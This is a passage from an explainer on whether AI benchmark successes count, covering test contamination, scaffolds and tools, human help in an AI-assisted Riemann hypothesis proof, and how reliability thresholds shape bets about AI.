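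These drops are harder to interpret than the ones on GSM1k, since new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. A good score is ambiguous too, because a model that has memorized the method for a template will succeed with any numbers. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of up to 65%, came instead from adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. For example, one question mentioned that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, and models subtracted the five. This is a serious failure, but it is mainly evidence that irrelevant details distract models, because the extra clause makes the question harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

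A third method compares a model's scores on questions published before its training cutoff, the last date from which its developer collected data, with its scores on questions published afterwards. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. A gap that wide is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the older problems. A small gap would be weaker evidence, because problems on such a site may get harder over the years. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called RealMath that takes its material only from papers posted after the cutoff.

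The GSM8K and Codeforces results come from models that companies have long since replaced, so they don't describe current systems. The methods are still in use, though. For example, the question families in Google DeepMind's 2026 exam follow the same idea as the GSM-Symbolic templates.

### SWE-bench Verified: recited fixes and faulty tests

A model that can recite a test has almost certainly seen it. In February 2026 OpenAI cited models' ability to do this as one of its two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, then a standard measure of programming ability. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, where the original fixes were already public. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes tests it cannot see.

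OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three other models about every problem, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a snippet of the bug's description. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, supplied the new line of code and details of the task description. The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude quoted several lines word for word, but the repair had deleted those lines, so any model attempting the problem is given them.

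GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and might have hinted at them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so nobody can work out how much of a score came from memory.

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests rejected correct answers. Software engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem load a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The original repair for another problem fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

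These were the hardest problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If a system needs inside knowledge to solve those, it can score at most about 84% without it. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The two defects also interact, because memory helps most when a test requires something the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it recalling that Django, the software in question, added this parameter around version 4.1. A skeptic therefore cannot count every missing point as a lack of skill, and a small rise near the top of the scale is weak evidence of progress.

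OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A private test avoids this kind of exposure, but skeptics will still want to know who has a copy. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems. It disclosed OpenAI's funding only when OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, without saying what access OpenAI had to the problems. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement.

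Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know, and Epoch conceded it should have been more open with them.

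In a reply to the post, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke it, but a verbal promise is weak assurance for a skeptic. The promise also covers only training, and a company that can score its models on a test whenever it likes can still use the scores to choose between them.

The held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI does not have, allow a check like the one with GSM1k. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On the harder Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

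The ten-point gap on the main set suggests contamination, but only 53 of the set's 290 problems were held out, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way. OpenAI could have had no advantage or a large one.

The gap on Tier 4 is in the opposite direction, and it had appeared before. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't have. If the two groups were equally hard, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier, so the comparison could hide a modest benefit from access. Still, the result shows that these models can solve some Tier 4 problems whose solutions their developer never had.

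Faulty questions also complicate these results. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The scores above came before that update. Held-out sets remain the usual safeguard, and some of the ARC-AGI puzzles are also kept hidden. A held-out set is convincing only if it is large and as hard as the rest of the test.

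### First Proof

In February 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues, a team of 11 mathematicians, tried a design that depended less on anyone's promises. They published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had not yet written about in public. They posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them in advance without letting any system read them, and released the readable versions on February 13, about a week after the questions.

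The questions were not completely secret. The team had tried about 20 candidates on commercial models, and Google kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, though the team had refused permission to train on it. Relevant material for two of the answers was also already public. Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of the proof for question 1 on his homepage. ChatGPT found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof, which Hairer did not accept. On question 10, a model gave a better answer than Tammy Kolda's own, and Kolda then found its main idea in an older paper.

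In the team's own tests, public models from OpenAI and Google, given one attempt per prompt, produced essentially correct answers to questions 9 and 10. Daniel Litt, a mathematician outside the team, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three correct answers.

The companies' entries did better. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that an unreleased model attempted all ten questions and that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for question 2 was correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Google's system Aletheia with solving six. Aletheia submitted two answers to question 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one as valid and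 the other as containing a well-hidden fatal error.

The organizers did not grade the entries, so there is no official total. OpenAI's staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* said this help was strictly against the rules, though the organizers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. These disputes were about correctness and human help, and nobody showed that a model had seen the encrypted answers.

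The organizers ran the next batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems 24 hours and no human help, and had 30 experts grade the anonymous answers. They had first screened the candidate problems on models whose providers agreed to keep no data, and dropped two because the answers followed quickly from published results. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. A passing answer could contain minor errors, a threshold Scientific American called "somewhat murky".

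Problem 2 of First Proof was a new question that a system could answer by adapting an existing proof. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the problem for a different class of maps so that no system could simply cite his theorem. He wrote beforehand that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it. He expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

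Three of the four systems translated his proof. Two of them reused even the labels from his paper without citing him. Judged by what Schwartz said in advance, these systems succeeded at the easier version of the task, since they got the decisive idea from a published paper. But they had not seen the question or its answer, and adapting the proof correctly took some mathematical skill.

Other results in the same batch relied less on existing work. One system solved a problem about equations with random noise using a method that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Nature that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but tended to be further from the published literature.

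Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in ways that can be legitimate research. "Contamination" is a misleading word there, because human mathematicians do the same. A skeptic who objects to recombination is saying that the system lacks originality, and would need to name a task that tests originality.

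The third batch, in October 2026, brought the strongest results so far.

| Batch | Who ran the systems | Best result | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The entrants | 6 of 10 (Aletheia) | No official count |
| June 2026 | First Proof | 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) | 10 |

ProofCouncil is an academic team's scaffold, built mainly around OpenAI's models. According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the October problems on its own, and a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that both ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra had web search. They could look up methods, but the solutions were not public. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations,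 so it is still hard to tell from the answers how much they drew on earlier work.

### When the objection succeeds

The objection that a system had already seen the test succeeds when the system does clearly worse on new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Even then, it usually lowers the score without reducing it to zero. A model that gets 80% on a public test and 72% on a matching new one can still solve 72% of such problems. The drop reverses the verdict if the challenge required 75%, but not if it required 60%.

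The objection that a system had already seen the test fails when its score does not drop on a comparable new test, provided the new test is big enough to detect a drop. For a model that scores around 80%, GSM1k could reveal a difference of about three points. FrontierMath's 53 held-out problems could miss a difference of ten points. Without such a test, a skeptic who says that the system may have seen the questions has a good reason to ask for new ones, but has not yet shown that the success depended on earlier exposure.

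Whether contamination matters also depends on the wording of the challenge. Alexander and Vitor published their five prompts three years before the final test and set no condition on what a model could have seen, so Alexander could not lose the bet because of contamination.

The objection is weakest when the system solves a problem that nobody had solved before. In one example from Adamczewski and Bloom, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. A model cannot have memorized an answer that did not exist, though someone still has to check that no forgotten paper contains it.

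Open problems lose this advantage once somebody publishes a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other AI models solved none. In October OpenAI released over 700 proofs, and Epoch AI notes that these solved many of the 68 problems at once. If a model trained after that release solves one of the problems OpenAI's proofs covered, it may only be repeating the published proof.

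## Whether tools, added software and human help count

A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had found, but it may have had help finding it. It may have run code or worked inside a scaffold that prompted it with the same question thousands of times, and a mathematician may have told it which ideas to pursue. Most challenges don't specify whether "AI cannot do this" refers to a model alone, a model with tools, or a model with a person guiding it.

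Even a bare model is hard to define. Some commercial products generate many answers to each question and return only one. A skeptic who rules out scaffolds has to decide whether to rule out the ones companies build into their products too.

### ARC-AGI and a search through programs

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the puzzles that became ARC-AGI. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

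Chollet separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to learn new skills from very little data. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models do well on most benchmarks because memorization helps, and badly on ARC-AGI because each puzzle has a new rule. He thought progress would come from combining deep learning with program search, which tries many short programs until one fits the examples. He and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, had just announced more than $1 million in prizes for solving the puzzles.

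Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a score of 50% on a sample of the public test puzzles. Greenblatt used OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining it, inside a scaffold that worked as follows:

1. It showed GPT-4o the grids, along with worked examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
2. It had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs that might carry out the rule.
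3. It ran each program on the example pairs, and asked GPT-4o to repair some of the failures after showing it what they had produced.
4. It chose among the programs that reproduced all the examples, and submitted their output for the new grid.

The method used about 8,000 programs per puzzle. It scored 43% on a set of puzzles that the organizers keep off the web, while GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt scored 5%.

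A proponent could say that an ordinary language model had gone from 5% to 43% with no new training, while Chollet could say that Greenblatt had combined a language model with program search, as Chollet had recommended. Chollet had already taken this position in the interview, when Patel brought up the previous record of 34%. Jack Cole's team had set that record with a language model that was trained on millions of artificial puzzles and kept learning from the examples in each test puzzle. Chollet did not count this as a success for language models alone, because an ordinary model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends.

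So he was not changing his criteria when he answered Greenblatt. But his position makes the challenge narrower than "language models can't do ARC-AGI" suggests. It concerns a fixed network that answers without an external search procedure, and few people who use AI care whether it works that way.

Search can solve some puzzles without a language model. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-4o contributed programs sensible enough that a few thousand attempts often included a correct one.

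### The o3 scores

ARC Prize, the organization Chollet and Knoop set up, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the hidden puzzles in December 2024.

| Setting | Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computing | 6 | 75.7% | about $20 |
| Higher computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | about $3,400 |

The second cost is based on ARC Prize's statement that the higher setting used 172 times as much computing. In 2025 the organization raised its estimates about tenfold, which would bring the cost of one puzzle to more than $30,000, compared with about $5 for a person to solve it.

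The higher score passed the 85% required for the main prize, but o3 was not eligible. Contest entries had to run offline on a small budget, which excluded every commercial model. The same run can therefore meet a challenge that has no cost limit and fail one that does.

Chollet accepted the result as a real advance. He argued that no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 do the same, so o3's score could not have come from brute force alone. The two sides agreed on the score but disagreed about what sort of system had achieved it. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would have made it a hybrid of the kind he favored. An OpenAI researcher described o3's predecessor, o1, as just a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers.

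Skeptics also objected that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles (300 of 400), while people can solve these puzzles without hundreds of practice examples. The organizers had published the training set for developers to use, so OpenAI was allowed to train on it, and each hidden puzzle had its own rules. But Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, and 300 examples make the format and the common tricks familiar.

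OpenAI said the o3 model it released in April 2025 had no ARC-AGI training. The model scored 53% at its medium setting, 22 points below the lower of the December scores. The drop could come from the lack of that training, from the model's use of less computing, or from the changes OpenAI made to adapt it for chat.

### ARC Prize's rules on scaffolds

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, and the average tester solved 60%. The leading models solved only a few percent at first. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% for less than a dollar per puzzle. In December a small company, Poetiq, ran the same model inside software that repeatedly proposed, tested and revised solutions, and reached 54% at about $31 per puzzle.

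Within days, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached about the same score without an outside scaffold, at roughly half the cost. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, also without one. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once, so Google had in effect built something like a scaffold into the product. If a skeptic said in 2025 that models would need outside software to pass ARC-AGI-2, this result refutes the claim only if the built-in search counts as part of the model.

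The organizers deal with the ambiguity by keeping separate rankings, so readers can decide which comparison they care about. Their prize contest requires entries to run offline with limited computing. For the first two versions of ARC-AGI, they also list commercial models and scaffolds that they have tested themselves, and show the cost beside the score.

The main ranking for ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is stricter. The test consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The organizers give every model the same simple prompt and allow no scaffold designed for the games. Developers of such scaffolds can report their results on a separate community list.

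This rule exists because someone who has played the games can build their own understanding into the software. In one of the organizers' comparisons, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The scaffold evidently supplied something specific to the first game, since a general scaffold should have helped at least a little with both.

People can complete all the games, while the best model at launch scored below 1%. The launch scores describe systems from spring 2026, which companies have since replaced. The rule will need interpreting as models improve. For example, if a model writes its own scaffold while playing, there is little reason to exclude the scaffold, because it contains no help from a person.

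### Apple's puzzle study

A ban on tools can also make a system look weaker than it is in ordinary use. This was the main complaint about *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Marcus had welcomed in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the paper in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that they could gradually make larger. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its reasoning switched on, and a similar pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models had to list every move and could not run code, and a simulator checked the moves.

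One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There is also a spare peg. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes twice as many moves as n − 1 disks, plus one, for a total of 2^n − 1.

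| Disks | Moves, 2^n − 1 | Output at 10 tokens per move | Chance of no mistake if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model failed completely. Claude solved seven disks somewhat less than 80% of the time and eight disks hardly ever. The models wrote less reasoning as they neared the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a basic limit in carrying out exact steps.

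### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but people took its three main objections seriously.

One objection was that the models had run out of space. Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens, which at ten tokens per move is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. A failure at 15 disks therefore shouldn't count against a model that had to list every move. But the failures began at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. A model could have written every move twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, and stayed well under the limit.

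Accumulated slips don't explain the failures well either. If Claude made mistakes at a constant rate and solved seven disks 80% of the time, it should have solved eight disks about 64% of the time. A sudden collapse suggests it began doing something different. People who repeated the test saw models write that the list of moves would be too long and describe the pattern instead. Stopping early would explain some of the failures, and it fits the finding that the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. A skeptic can still call this a failure, since the instructions asked for every move, but it is weaker evidence that the model could not have continued.

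Another objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents must share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues scored models as failing it. This was an error, and the results for those sizes are invalid. The error does not affect the three-pair puzzle, which models also failed although it takes only 11 crossings. Claude could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, so length alone was not the problem. Perhaps it had seen many more worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi than to the river crossing.

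The third objection was that the models could write a short program to print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks. If the question is whether AI can solve the Tower of Hanoi, such a program answers it completely, and most programmers would solve the puzzle the same way. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may be recalling it. Shojaee and colleagues had asked whether a model could carry out a long procedure itself, and a model that has an interpreter run the procedure has not shown that it can.

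Most people would also make a mistake in 1,023 moves, especially without disks in front of them. Marcus answered that computers should do better than people, much as he had answered Alexander about people's reasoning errors. He added that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. But a model that loses count may still be able to reason, just as a person may.

A later experiment completed far more moves without an interpreter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their scaffold prompted the model for one move at a time, gave it the current position and the rule to apply, and took repeated votes on each move. This refutes the idea that language models can't take part in a long exact procedure. But the scaffold kept track of the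 puzzle and the researchers supplied the rule, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could plan the solution.

### The argument for hybrid systems

Marcus agreed that some models could solve the puzzles with code and counted this as a success for his own position. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks need to work with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables as ordinary software does. In July 2025 he made the same argument about o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which improved on some tests when they could run code.

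He deserves credit for the prediction, which he made decades before language models could call an interpreter. Many of the best systems now use one. If his challenge was that neural networks would be unreliable at exact calculation without symbolic help, a success with tools is what he expected.

It is much less clear that this supports his broader criticism of how companies build AI. They gave the language model access to existing software, and the model wrote the programs itself. They did not have to replace it with another kind of system. A critic who calls language models a dead end, and then counts a language model with a Python interpreter as a vindication, is using "language model" in a narrower sense than most readers would.

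AI models do not always need tools. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language without a formal proof checker. This counts against the claim that neural networks need a symbolic system to reason, but not against the weaker claim that they are more reliable with one.

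A skeptic who favors hybrids should therefore state what would count against the theory. If failures without tools and successes with tools both support it, only tests without tools are informative. The skeptic also has to say which tools are symbolic, because every language model runs on ordinary software and a loose enough definition would make all of them hybrids.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

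Tools and human guidance were at issue in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Roughly, the hypothesis implies that the true count of primes up to n is always within about the square root of n of that model's prediction. For n = 1,000,000, the error would be at most on the order of 1,000.

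Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and several proof checkers accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

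The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, so the disagreement is about who or what produced it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics, but also says that Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's assistance. If that description is right, the proof shows what a mathematician and a model can do together, but doesn't by itself show that the model is better than mathematicians.

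Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the idea that AI had done it alone. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done so. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI, had guided the work for months. Marcus quoted the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

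Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the same help more modestly, crediting "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. "Prompting" suggests asking good questions, without the suggestion in "guidance" that the person knows where the answer lies. Alpöge's own account includes some of both kinds of help.

### Who did the decisive work

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he began with a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas could work together, then guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

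He gives one example of what the model contributed. An older proof of a related result, for a different number system, relies on a property called multiplicity that is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found that a theta lift, a standard way of carrying functions from one mathematical setting to another, could imitate this property. Claude then suggested chaining about √X such lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

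He also admits he has little mastery of the advanced theory that this part of the proof uses. His description of the steps in which Claude was the expert partly paraphrases the model's summary. This is strong evidence that he did not simply tell Claude what to write, since he could not have supplied steps he is still learning to follow.

Alpöge is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. But he has wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, so he also has a strong reason to claim as much of the credit as he can, and he gives a good deal of it away. His account is probably right about the general division of labor, though nobody outside Anthropic can check who proposed each idea.

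The description of months of guidance also needs qualification. Alpöge writes of working with Claude on many subjects "in recent months", but the timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes for this proof runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks. It starts with a technique from results that OpenAI had released that day, so another company's AI work also helped. The six weeks don't include the years Alpöge had spent learning the tools that the problem might need.

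Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* supports Marcus on the main point. It reports that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Human help therefore does not explain all of AI's successes in mathematics. When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that it had used difficult mathematics produced by people, but that no person should get credit for the solution.

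Some of the harshest critics of the announcement gave Alpöge less credit than Marcus did. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called the program "AI-generated" and argued that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for it, or even to understand it. Both the association and Marcus are skeptical of AI companies, but the association wanted to criticize them for avoiding accountability, while Marcus wanted to correct an exaggerated view of AI.

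The word "credit" causes part of the trouble because it covers several things. David Holmes, a mathematician who co-wrote a widely signed declaration on AI in the field, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had traditionally combined having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions about the work. Here Alpöge and Claude both seem to have contributed ideas, but only Alpöge can take responsibility. Only the ideas bear directly on a challenge about mathematical ability.

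A paper's byline also gives a judge very little evidence of who had the ideas, because companies follow different conventions. OpenAI has signed its recent results as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

### What Lean and its library contributed

Marcus also applied the hybrid argument to the proof. Lean is a symbolic system, and Mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics, written over several years by hundreds of people or more. He argued that a field such as medicine has nothing comparable, because a computer cannot check a treatment the way it checks a proof. He compared the result with Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

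The point about checking is a good one, because a model that can check each step can make many attempts and keep only what works, and few fields allow that. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, likewise raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Lean checks arguments without suggesting what to try, so it could not have proposed the chain of theta lifts. Without Lean, Alpöge and Claude might have found the same argument but been unable to convince anyone. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates and none that had them.

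The charge of brute force is weaker. Marcus's figure of 250,000 pages came from Alpöge's announcement. The day after Marcus's post, Alpöge said that the figure had been a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. That is still enormous, but whether a text that people can't yet read counts as a proof is a separate dispute. De Toffoli and Duede take the skeptical side in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

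Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein checked that version too, and it passed. Because the proof could be shortened this much in five days, its success did not depend on its length, although Claude may have tried a great many ideas before it found the right ones. The number of failed attempts would be better evidence of brute force than the number of pages.

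The short version also makes the library look more important. The original code was about eight times the size of Mathlib, while the compact edition is about one twenty-fifth the size of Mathlib. Neither ratio measures who did the hard part, since a few lines with a new idea can matter more than a million lines of routine algebra. But the ratios show why a challenge should specify whether the system may use an existing library.

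### Taking the help away

A better way to assess help is to ask whether an earlier system would have succeeded with the same help, and whether the helper would have succeeded alone. If the earlier system would have succeeded, the result is no evidence of progress in the model. If the helper would have succeeded alone, the newer system may have saved time without doing anything the helper couldn't. If neither would have succeeded, the newer system contributed something necessary, and the skeptic can't attribute the whole result to the help.

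The help may be necessary as well as the model. There may then be no correct percentage of credit for the person and the model, just as a safe that needs two keys does not open 50% because of each. Knowing whether the help was necessary is still useful, because it shows whether a claim about the model alone is true.

Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi that rely on code do badly on this test. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle without a language model, as Simon's did in the 1950s, so success with code shows at most that a model can write or recall such a program. The million-move run has the same weakness, because a simple program could have applied the rule the researchers gave the model.

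Greenblatt's result does better. The scaffold required a model that could write plausible programs, and it raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. Running the same search with an older model such as GPT-3.5 would show how much of the 43% depended on GPT-4o's own skill. Chollet reasoned similarly when he argued that extra computing power would not have let GPT-4 match o3.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the evidence about what the helper could have done alone favors crediting the model. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, and Alpöge did not know the theory behind the last steps well enough to have supplied them quickly. He might have found a proof eventually, since as a student he had planned to take up the problem decades later, so the test needs a time limit. Another person may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written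 without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

Nobody has reported what an earlier Claude would have done with Alpöge's hints, or what the same Claude would have done without them. Anthropic could test both if it has kept the conversations and the models. It could give the hints to an older version, and give the newer one only the problem and the mathematics that was public before October 6. Neither could use web search or have training data from after the announcement, and Anthropic would have to run each version several times.

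Whether human help affects a bet also depends on the bet's terms. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. That bet requires only a resolution, so it doesn't matter whether the decisive idea came from Alpöge or from Claude. A bet that AI would prove the hypothesis "on its own" would still be open to dispute, because the bettors would need to agree on how many hints a person could give before the proof no longer counted as the model's own.

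## Whether one success is enough

"AI can prove theorems" could mean that some system has proved a theorem, or that anyone who gives a system a theorem can expect a proof. Someone who hits the bullseye once in 50 throws can hit it in the first sense but not the second, because their next throw will probably miss.

One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that no system can do a task, but not the claim that no system can be relied on to do it, because a system that succeeded today may fail at the same task tomorrow.

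A skeptic who wrote that AI "cannot" do something changes the literal terms of the challenge by asking for a second success after seeing the first. Asking for more successes is consistent with "cannot reliably", but the skeptic still has to say how often the system must succeed, because the required rate greatly affects how good the system has to be.

### How little the picture bet required

To win his bet with Vitor, Scott Alexander needed at least one correct image out of ten on at least three of the five prompts. Suppose that a model gets each image right with the same probability p on every prompt, and that the images are independent. The model fails a prompt only if all ten images are wrong, so its chance of passing a given prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^10.

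If a model has a one-half chance of passing each prompt, it is as likely to pass at least three of the five as to fail at least three, so the bet is even. This happens when each image has a probability p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 1 in 15, of being right. If the terms had required all 50 images to be right, an even bet would have needed p^50 = 0.5, or p of about 98.6%.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing one prompt | Chance of winning the bet | Chance that all 50 are right |
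|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | practically 0 |
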